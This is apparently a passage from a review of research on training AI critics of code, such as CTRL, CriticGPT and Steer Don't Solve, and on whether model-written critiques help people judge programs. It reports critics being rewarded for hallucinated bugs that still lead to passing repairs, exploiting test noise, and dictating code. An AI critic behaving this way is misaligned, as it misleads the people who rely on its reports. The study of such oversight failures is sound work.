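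Accuracy may explain most of the difference. On a quick reading, the researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques to be clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. If clearly wrong critiques never led to a passing repair, the remaining critiques succeeded about 56% of the time for GPT-4 and 58% for people. These estimates are rough because a generator can sometimes fix a program despite a bad critique. The programmers also expressed doubt in seven critiques, while GPT-4 never did.

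Olausson and colleagues also compared repairing programs with writing new ones from scratch. GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, using its own critiques, as when it wrote 20 new programs. It did slightly worse when it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times than when it wrote 22 new ones. But GPT-3.5 did better with critiques from GPT-4 than with its own critiques or with new programs, however many programs it was allowed to generate. The study is small, its models are old, and the researchers didn't record how long the programmers took. Still, it shows that a generator may be able to fix a program once it has a correct explanation that it couldn't produce itself.

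### Rewarding a critique for the repair it leads to

To train a critic, developers need some way to mark its critiques. People can rate them, which is how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Xie and colleagues avoid human ratings by marking the repair instead. In their method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), the generator writes a program y′ for task x, the critic writes a critique c, and the generator uses it to write a revised program y. Training changes only the critic, to maximise

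J = average of R(y)

where R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions forbid the critic to supply a solution. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the critic trained on 18,820 problems from programming competitions.

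At first, very few critiques lead to a passing revision, so reinforcement learning alone would have little to reward. The researchers first showed the critic a hint based on the test results. If the program failed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashed, the hint gave the error. If it failed every test, the hint recommended starting again, and if it passed them all, the hint recommended brief praise. The critic could use the hint but not mention it in the critique. The researchers then fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques without the hints, a form of self-distillation.

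The second stage uses GRPO on groups of eight critiques of the same program. The generator writes one revision from each critique, and the test result of that revision is the critique's reward. This reward is noisy because a good critique gets none if the generator carries it out incorrectly. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward, but the network's predictions were too unstable to be useful.

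They tested the critic on CodeContests, a collection of difficult competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. They report the share of all problems where each critic turned a wrong program right, and the share where it turned a right program wrong. The last two columns below convert these into shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs.

| Critic | pass@1 after one revision (%) | Faulty programs repaired (%) | Correct programs broken (%) |
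|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.5 | 23 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, shown test results | 11.76 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 10.67 | 5.3 | 26 |
| CTRL after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.8 | 38 |
| CTRL after fine-tuning and GRPO | 11.76 | 5.1 | 11 |

Fine-tuning alone did not raise the pass rate above the rate with the untrained critic. The fine-tuned critic led to more repairs, but it also caused the generator to break 38% of the programs that were already correct. About two thirds of the improvement from GRPO came from breaking fewer correct programs. The finished critic, which saw no test results, did as well as an untrained critic that saw them.

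Repeating the critique and revision raised the pass rate to 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, although the critic had trained only on single rounds. The rounds stop once the critic's verdict is "correct", which helps protect programs that are already right.

### Why false alarms limit repeated critiques

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with a model that has two states, in which a program is either correct or wrong. Let p be the chance that the program is correct before a round, k the chance that a correct program stays correct, and r the chance that the round repairs a wrong one. After the round, the chance that it is correct is

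p′ = k p + r (1 − p)

Suppose the generator starts with a success rate of 0.10, and the critic has k = 0.9 and r = 0.3. After one round, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.36. After two it is about 0.52. It settles where repairs and breakages balance, at

p* = r / (r + 1 − k)

which is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With a weaker critic, for which k = 0.7 and r = 0.15, the rate rises to 0.21 and then 0.26, and settles at 0.33. Most of that drop comes from breaking correct programs. If only the repair rate fell to 0.15, the success rate would settle at 0.60, but if only k fell to 0.7, it would settle at 0.50.

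A round of critique helps only if the generator's success rate is below p*, because above that point the critic breaks more programs than it repairs. If a generator is right 95% of the time and the critic breaks one in a hundred correct programs, the critic has to repair at least 19% of the faulty ones to keep the success rate from falling. Critics therefore need to raise fewer false alarms as generators improve.

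This happened in the published results on MBPP+, a version of the beginner Python exercises with more tests. Qwen2.5-Coder was right 77.83% of the time before any critique. GPT-4o's critiques repaired 17% of the faulty programs and broke 5% of the correct ones. Those rates give a settling point of about 76% under the model, and the success rate fell to 77.46% after one round and 74.60% after five. The CTRL critic's critiques repaired only 11% of the faulty programs but broke less than 2% of the correct ones, and the success rate rose to 78.84% after one round.

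The model overestimates success in later rounds because it treats every faulty program as equally likely to be repaired. Based on the trained critic's first-round results on CodeContests, it predicts a success rate of 22% after five rounds and 32% eventually, well above the 16.24% that the researchers measured. The easier repairs presumably come first, leaving programs that the generator can't fix or the critic can't diagnose. The example's repair rate of 0.3 is also about six times the trained critic's rate on those problems.

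A judge can also choose among the successive versions of a program. Xie and colleagues simulated this with two imperfect judges. The better judge accepted 70% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and the worse judge accepted 60% and 30%. The worse judge choosing among programs revised with good critiques outperformed the better judge choosing among independent attempts. A critic can therefore partly make up for a poor judge by giving it more correct programs to choose from.

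### Can the trained critic help a stronger generator?

Xie and colleagues also used their critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's pass@1 rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one critique and 25.45% after five. When GPT-4o critiqued its own programs, its pass@1 rose to 20.97% after one round and fell back to 20.61% after five. The researchers regard this as evidence for scalable oversight, since a weaker model improved a stronger one's work.

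The other benchmarks give less support. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o started at 32.32% and reached 33.39% after one critique from the trained critic. It did better with its own critiques, at 34.82%, and best with those of the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, at 35.36%. Training seems to have made the critic less useful to GPT-4o on these problems. On MBPP+, the trained critic made almost no difference. Averaged over the three benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 0.35 points higher after one round with the trained critic than with its own critiques. The critic trained only on Qwen's mistakes, which may partly explain why its advantage didn't carry over reliably.

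### A useful critique can still be false

CTRL rewards a critique when the revised program passes, whether or not the critique is true. Xie and colleagues print a critique that illustrates the problem. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program adds the number of substrings that meet the first condition to the number that meet the second, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6, although there are only 3 substrings.

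The critique correctly mentions the overlap between the two conditions. It then reports that the program doesn't consider every substring. This bug is hallucinated, because each of the two counts is complete. The critique recommends checking every substring with nested loops. A generator that follows this advice can write a correct program, but it will be slower than one that subtracts the overlap. If the tests are short enough for the slower program to finish, the critic isn't penalized for the false statement.

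Two other measurements are consistent with this example. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs revised with the trained critic ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% of programs revised with GPT-4o's critiques. On CodeContests, programs revised with the trained critic had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 after self-critique. A bad first attempt may need large changes, but a critic can also be rewarded when its critique leads the generator to start again, even if the critique didn't identify the original fault. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how often the critic's statements were true.

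### Rewarding a correct verdict

Another approach rewards the critic for correctly predicting whether a program passes. In *Critique-Coder*, the model writes a critique ending in "True" or "False" and earns the reward if that verdict matches a label based on the test results. No generator has to revise the program, so each reward takes less computation than in CTRL. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation before the verdict is accurate or helpful, and if half the programs pass, guessing earns half the maximum reward on average.

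The labels are also imprecise. Some slow tests time out even on correct programs, so the researchers labelled a program "True" if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that fails three of its 30 tests because of a bug is therefore labelled "True", and a critic that identifies the bug and answers "False" gets no reward.

Critique practice improved the 4-billion-parameter model's average score across coding benchmarks only when it was mixed with ordinary training.

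| Share of training spent on critiques (%) | Average coding score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 47.2 |
| 50 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 44.5 |

The model scored 44.8% before this training, so practising only critiques made it slightly worse at coding. The researchers suggest that it became too inclined to judge solutions instead of producing them. The benchmarks measured only coding, so this result doesn't show that critique-only training produces bad critics. In the one test of the model as a critic, it wrote ten programs per problem, critiqued each 64 times and submitted the one it had most often judged correct. This didn't improve its score.

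*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) uses the same kind of reward to train critics of coding agents. Its critic reads the record of everything an agent did while working on a software issue, writes an analysis and decides whether the agent succeeded. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed attempts at the same issues and explained why the outcomes differed. Hu and Chong fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 of these analyses, then trained it with GRPO on a much larger set of attempts that had test results but no analyses.

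The critic's accuracy in judging 43,445 new attempts rose from 57% to 66% after fine-tuning and to 78% after GRPO. About 66% of the attempts had succeeded, so a critic that approved everything would have matched the fine-tuned model. The original model came close to approving everything, recognising only 51 of 14,704 failures. The final critic rejected 64% of the failed attempts and 15% of the successful ones. Hu and Chong haven't yet evaluated whether its explanations are sound, so they may not have improved along with its verdicts.

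*ExecuCritic* trains its critic to do slightly more. The critic learns to predict whether a program passes, score passing programs above failing ones by a set margin, and assign each failure one of seven types, such as timeout, wrong use of a library or "unknown". After training, its diagnoses matched the test output with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 65%, compared with 38% for an untrained critic. This checks part of the critic's account of a fault, but a label such as "assertion mismatch" does not explain which requirement the program violates.

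The generator trains at the same time, using the critic's scores only as far as they agree with the tests. Its advantage for attempt i becomes

Ã_i = A_i + α ρ S_i

where A_i is the usual GRPO advantage, S_i is the critic's score relative to the group, α is a fixed weight of 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic ranks the programs much as the tests do, ρ is close to 1 and its scores count. If its ranking is unrelated to the results, ρ is close to zero and training falls back on the tests.

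With Qwen3-8B, the average over six coding benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO without a critic. The average fell to 46.0% when the critic was trusted equally in every group, so checking its agreement with the test results produced much of the benefit. Leaving out the training on failure types lowered the average to 46.7%. But if every attempt in a group fails, as can happen on hard tasks, the test results contain no ranking to compare with the critic's, so its scores are presumably ignored and the generator still learns nothing from the group.

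### Adding a judge's opinion of the critique

*SCOPE* rewards its critic for both the repair and the critique itself. The critic is a 7-billion-parameter model originally built to write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The researchers chose it because it had been trained to break problems into smaller goals. Each critique lists what the program must do, where the draft falls short and which unusual cases to check. One task is to count the three-digit even numbers that can be formed from a set of digits. For the digits 0, 2 and 2, the answer is two (202 and 220), but the draft also counted 022. The critic identified the missing rule against leading zeros, which was enough to guide a small repair.

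The first part of the reward measures how closely the critique resembles one by DeepSeek-V3 and how highly GPT-5.2 rates it. The second part is

score of the revised program − score of the draft

where the score gives some credit for passing only part of the tests. Subtracting the draft's score makes less difference than it may seem to. GRPO compares critiques of the same draft, so the subtracted number is the same for the whole group and cancels out. The real differences from CTRL are the partial credit and the judge's opinion.

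The researchers said they wanted GPT-5.2, the judge, to reward critiques that are concise, based on the draft and useful for a repair. They also worried that the critic would exploit noise in the test results without other guidance. A judge could in principle also penalise a false critique that happens to produce a working program, though this was not their stated aim. They did not test a version that isolates either part of the reward.

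Training the critic improved the results only a little. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the generator alone solved 36. With the untrained critic it solved 64, with the fine-tuned critic 62, and with the fully trained critic 69, or 39.4%. On 148 hard problems from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of programming libraries, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 62 to 63. Most of the gain over the generator alone therefore came before reinforcement learning. Some of it may have come from having another attempt, which can't be ruled out because there was no comparison with fresh attempts.

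The repairs were fairly compact. On BigCodeBench, the final program typically differed from the generator's unaided attempt by 28 lines, compared with 35 for a rival method whose critic could see the test results.

### Small critics for large agents

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, train critics without using test results. Their critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters and advise much larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and gives a sentence or two of general advice.

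The critic first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then judged 29% of the small critic's advice to be both correct and specific, 53% to point in the right direction but be too vague, and 18% to be wrong. It judged 67% of Claude's advice to be both correct and specific. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a reward model. The critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and Claude chose the best and worst by how correct and clear they were.

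On SWE-bench Verified, the best trained critic for each of six agents raised the share of issues solved by between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points. The smallest gain was from 8.8% to 14.4% (a relative increase of 64%), for Qwen3-32B, and the largest was from 21.6% to 37.6% (74%), for GLM-4.7-Flash. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report whichever of the two intervals between critiques worked better on the benchmark itself.

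Some of the improvement came from getting the agent to submit its work, which has little to do with finding flaws. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted in only 36% of runs. The best critic raised this to 83%, helped by a reminder to submit that appears after step 100 of 150. Even an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the share of issues GLM solved to 29.8%. The results for GPT-OSS-120B are better evidence for the training, because that agent already submitted its work 95% of the time. The untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered its success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, but after both stages of training the same critic raised it to 34.8%.

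Untrained critics tended to give the same advice whatever had gone wrong. Of the 354 errors that an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic reported, 330 were failures to check the work, for which its advice was to run the tests. A trained critic was more specific. In one case, an agent's editing command inserted extra copies of the same method every time it ran. The critic detected the repetition and told the agent to edit the file another way, and the agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

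The researchers forbade code in the critiques after finding that agents copied it into their patches. With Claude itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues when Claude could give detailed instructions, compared with 26.8% when it gave only general advice. But in 23 of the 50 tasks examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came straight from Claude's detailed comments, while this happened in only one task with general advice. The detailed critiques had become partial rewrites, so the higher success rate mostly reflected Claude's ability to write the patch.

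Any reward based on a successful repair encourages the critic to dictate code, since that is the surest way for a capable critic to get a passing revision. CTRL and *Steer, Don't Solve* both rely on instructions to prevent this. Dictating code is a poor strategy for a small critic. Qwen3-32B solved 13.8% of the issues with an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on general advice and 12.6% with one trained on detailed advice.

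Small critics are also much cheaper. For the two Qwen agents, the whole system cost $0.03 to $0.04 per issue with a trained 8-billion-parameter critic and $0.17 to $0.27 with Claude as the critic. But the agents in the experiment were weak by present standards, and none solved more than 22% of the issues alone. When an agent already solves most of the issues, a critic has fewer failures to fix and more correct solutions that it could break.

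### Flaws that tests don't detect

All of these critics need tests or a stronger model during training but not afterwards, so a developer could train a critic on code that has tests and use it on code that has none. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that judgement can transfer in this way. Their critic, trained only on programming, chose the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

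But a critic trained on test results learns about the flaws that tests detect, and may learn to ignore others. Suppose a program passes every test but stores passwords as readable text. In the first stage of CTRL, the hint says the program is correct and recommends brief praise. In the second stage, a critique that mentions the passwords gets no more reward than one that approves the program, and gets less if the generator breaks something while changing the storage. The same would happen with the three-numbers program if its tests contained no zeros or negative numbers. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts would also lose its reward for rejecting either program.

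A stronger model, such as Claude or GPT-5.2, can catch such flaws because it can flag readable passwords without a test. Training on its judgments is a good way to make a small, cheap critic that works nearly as well as an expensive one. This is less helpful for supervising the strongest generators, since no stronger model is available to judge their code, and the small critic will tend to miss the same flaws its teacher misses.

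Another option is to make the critic's claim testable. In *ExecCritic* (2026, unrelated to *ExecuCritic*), a model reads a software issue and writes a test for it. The model's reward rises with the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of incorrect patches that fail it. A false claim is therefore less likely to earn a reward than in CTRL. However, training requires patches already known to be correct or incorrect, and the claim must concern behaviour that a test can check.

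Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, train a critic using what programmers did with the code instead of tests. They collected about 38,000 conversations between users and coding agents and divided them into pieces of work. For 4% of the pieces, they could measure what share of the agent's lines survived in the final version that the project accepted. Because so few pieces had this measurement, the critic also learned to predict 24 signs of how the work had gone, such as inadequate testing or a frustrated user.

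Critics trained only on benchmark results were no better than chance at predicting these real outcomes. Their AUC, the probability that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, was between 0.45 and 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained on tests may therefore not be useful in ordinary software work. However, surviving code can still contain an unnoticed flaw, and this critic produces scores and labels instead of written critiques. Its scores could in principle replace the tests in CTRL's reward, but a critic trained with that reward would learn to recommend whatever changes the scores favour, including any that programmers accept by mistake.

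## Do model-written critiques help people judge code?

A human judge often has no unit tests to expose a false critique. A critic therefore helps only if both it reports real flaws that the judge would have missed and the judge can tell when a critique is wrong.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws, mainly in summaries rather than code. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. In half of the trials, they also saw eight critiques by a model trained on human examples and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

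Labellers who accepted false criticisms would have inflated that figure. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each one. Labellers found these flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so the help barely changed the share of false criticisms.

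The critiques also made people harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor flaws. It is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because summaries have no objective score to compare them with. The task was fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so a critic had limited room to help.

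### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A judge can't check a flaw that the critic never mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and critiques them. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers pick one in three different ways:

- **Generation:** they pick at random.
- **Discrimination:** they pick the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
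- **Critique:** the model critiques both answers, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If choosing answers by a model's ratings works better than choosing them by its critiques, the ratings reflect something that the critiques leave out. This was true for summaries, and the gap was no smaller in larger models.

The missing information is sometimes a cue such as style rather than a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong with it. Similarly, a model might give a program a low rating merely because it looks like a beginner's work. A human judge couldn't check such a rating.

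On two simpler tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading comprehension questions, choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by discrimination. This may be because an automatic check discarded any false critiques. A critic can safely mention a flaw it is unsure about if a reliable check follows, but with code a person often has to do the checking.

### Why OpenAI paid people to insert bugs

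McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to Python code that ChatGPT had written for realistic requests. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which requires people to tell good critiques from bad ones. This is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the program, because a rater may be unable to confirm an obscure claim or notice that a critique has missed a serious flaw. Many programs also have no serious flaw to find.

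The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters could then check whether a critique mentioned a bug they already knew about. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers gave the contractors a critic model and asked for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less often about which critiques were better.

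Raters compared four critiques of the same program at a time. They used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and how good it was overall. They also recorded whether it contained any hallucinated bugs or any nitpicks (small, unhelpful complaints).

One of the published examples contains both a useful comment and an overstated one. The program should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, so it checks whether a file's full path starts with those characters. That check would also accept files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir-private`, and CriticGPT identified this security hole. But it also warned that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the request hadn't mentioned writing to them.

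### Training the critic and searching for better critiques

The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings of critiques.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. To control this trade-off, they added a search that runs each time the critic is used. Every comment in a critique starts by quoting a passage of the program. The search inserts the symbols that open a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. It generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four new ways. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it returns the one with the highest value of

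r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ is a setting that the developers choose. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

Developers can make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. The best setting depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed bug when people use the critiques to label training data. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure this, because each setting would have needed its own round of data collection and training.

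### What the ratings showed

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this special training would need about 30 times as much initial training computation to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

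The paper gives three main reasons why the contractors did worse, starting with the most important: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The contractors were experienced, and OpenAI also paid them to train ChatGPT, but a specialist might well have done better.

CriticGPT had an advantage on these bugs because it had trained on similar ones. A fairer test used bugs in ChatGPT's own code that a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating.

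| Comparison, on ChatGPT's own bugs | How often raters preferred the first (%) | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8 | 60.5–65.1 |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4 | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7 | 59.6–65.8 |

The usual 95% intervals would be almost twice as wide but still exclude 50%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says of the second row that people with help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time, but the researchers measured which critique another contractor preferred.

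Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. Their critiques were considerably more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. They seem to have helped mainly by removing false or trivial comments.

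The ratings of hallucinated bugs are less reliable than those of known bugs. Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a bug they had been told about than on the critique's other qualities. To recognise a hallucinated bug, a rater has to understand the code well enough to know the claim is false, and the raters came from the same pool of contractors who sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge.

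McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug, to compare discrimination with critique. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This shows that a critic can describe a flaw that a trained classifier misses, so a weak result from a classifier is poor evidence that a model can't find a bug. It doesn't show that critics were better overall, because these were the classifier's worst cases.

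### A second look at "flawless" answers

People had already caught the bugs in the table, but a critic is meant to find the ones they miss. McAleese and colleagues looked for missed problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. CriticGPT critiqued many of these answers, and whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that had first been rated flawless.

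The fourfold difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find flaws. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover all answers rated flawless. If CriticGPT had reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share in which a second contractor found problems unaided. CriticGPT would still have been useful, because people would have found as many bad answers by reviewing only that quarter as by reviewing every answer.

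Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. Most of the answers weren't code, so the result is better evidence of whether the critic works on unfamiliar tasks than of how well it helps people judge programs.

### Picking the correct program

A less prominent experiment in the same paper directly measured whether people could identify correct code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy.

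McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search. A better critic might do well on the same test, since people's accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will judge code more accurately after reading a critique they prefer.

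McAleese and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the main experiments. The programs were short, and the critic didn't have to navigate a project with many files. Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain.

### Do better labels produce a better model?

OpenAI wanted critics to help contractors give more accurate ratings, which would then train a better code model. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training. They didn't test this because it would have been too expensive. They would have had to collect ratings with and without critiques, train a model on each set and compare the programs the models wrote.

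They also warn that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce its own, and that a consistent bias may do more harm than scattered mistakes. If ten contractors misjudge ten programs for different reasons, their errors partly cancel out. But if all ten believe the critic's mistaken complaint about files opened only for reading, the reward model learns to penalise programs that open files this way, and the code model learns to avoid writing them.

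No later experiment is known to have completed this test for code critiques. The closest is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which studied general preferences between two answers. The same annotators labelled three similar datasets with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each.

| Help given to annotators | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
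| None (before adding these labels) | 71.0 |
| None | 71.4 |
| Model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before anyone relabelled the data, reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could therefore easily be noise, but the 3.2-point gain with the full procedure is too large for differences between the sets to explain.

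This comparison supports OpenAI's assumption that people give more useful labels when they have help. It doesn't isolate the value of critiques, because the annotators could also look up facts and have a language model run the code to check it. Liu and colleagues measured only the reward model here, so the comparison doesn't show whether a code model trained with the better labels would write better programs.

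### Reviewers may stop looking elsewhere

A critique can also affect how people read the rest of the program. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied this with 29 developers, almost all working professionals. The researchers inserted 48 flaws into 12 small programs. Some of the flaws were bugs, but most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The developers wrote 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that described every inserted flaw. The researchers had prepared these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

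| Starting point | Inserted flaws reported (median, %) | All issues reported (mean) | Time (mean, minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 7.7 | 42 |
| GPT-4's review | 50 | 11.8 | 56 |
| Review describing every inserted flaw | 100 | 9.6 | 57 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. This made their reviews longer without helping them report more of the inserted flaws. The additional issues from GPT-4 were mostly less serious, averaging 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2 for the inserted flaws. One flaw GPT-4 missed was a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

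GPT-4's reviews already mentioned 42% of the inserted flaws on average, so the developers added very few. Unaided developers found about half of the inserted flaws. If those with GPT-4's reviews had found half of the flaws GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%. That may be too much to expect, because those flaws were probably harder to find than average. But the developers with GPT-4's reviews also seem to have searched less widely. They commented on 371 different lines between them, mostly in places GPT-4 had already pointed to, while unaided developers commented on 484.

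Tufano and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of reporting an inserted flaw. But the experiment was small, and the standard error was large enough that the review could have halved or doubled those odds. The differences in time weren't statistically significant either. The third group's results suggest that people will accept correct critiques and report what they contain, though they still have to check each comment, so even a perfect critic may not save them time.

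These results are compatible with OpenAI's. CriticGPT was specially trained and found more bugs than the contractors, so people who mainly filtered its comments still produced better critiques than they would have written alone. GPT-4's reviews missed more than half of the inserted flaws, and developers who relied on them to decide where to look gained nothing. A critic's usefulness may depend on whether it finds more flaws than the person would alone.

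The critic in this experiment is now far out of date. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests current review agents, but it still cites a controlled study with these findings to describe how automated reviews affect professional reviewers.

### More confidence without better judgement

Two experiments published in July 2026 examined how a model's explanations affect people's trust and accuracy. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine changes to Python programs. For each change, GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting it. Participants saw the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a written review, or both with further explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

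Average trust rose with the amount of explanation, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5, although only the difference between the first and last was statistically significant after correction. People followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the review without the further explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have prompted people to question the model. But they shuffled the tasks incorrectly, so some sets of changes appeared more often with one kind of explanation than with another, and the changes themselves may account for part of the difference. Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of people's judgement, because they should disagree when the model is wrong.

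Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did measure how accurately programmers judge model-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has the required properties. Each of 86 programmers saw ten short functions and judged whether the assertion for each was correct. In one example, the function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates, but the assertion wrongly keeps duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two 1s.

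The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the faulty ones as faulty. They were equally confident in both cases. Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment, also written by a model, that explained what the assertion checked. On the whole, these comments didn't improve accuracy. Inaccurate or incomplete comments made people less accurate than precise ones did, and raised their average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25.

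These comments explained code without criticising it. A critique may have a different effect because it points to a particular fault, and the summary experiment with planted flaws shows that this can help readers find them. But the result for comments is a reason for caution about relying on people to catch a critic's mistakes. A false critique may sound as plausible as a true one, and a judge who feels more confident after reading it is less likely to run the code to check.

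Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before they see the automated review. This order would keep the automated review from directing their attention, and its comments could still add flaws they had missed. It wouldn't save time, and the researchers didn't test it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written changes to software, lists controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the research still needed.

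## Which flaws do critics miss in long or complex code?

Most of the critics described so far read short programs. A coding agent works on a repository, which contains all the files in a software project, and submits a *patch*, a set of changes to some of those files. To review a patch, a critic has to know what the user asked for and how the rest of the project behaves, but the patch contains little information about either.

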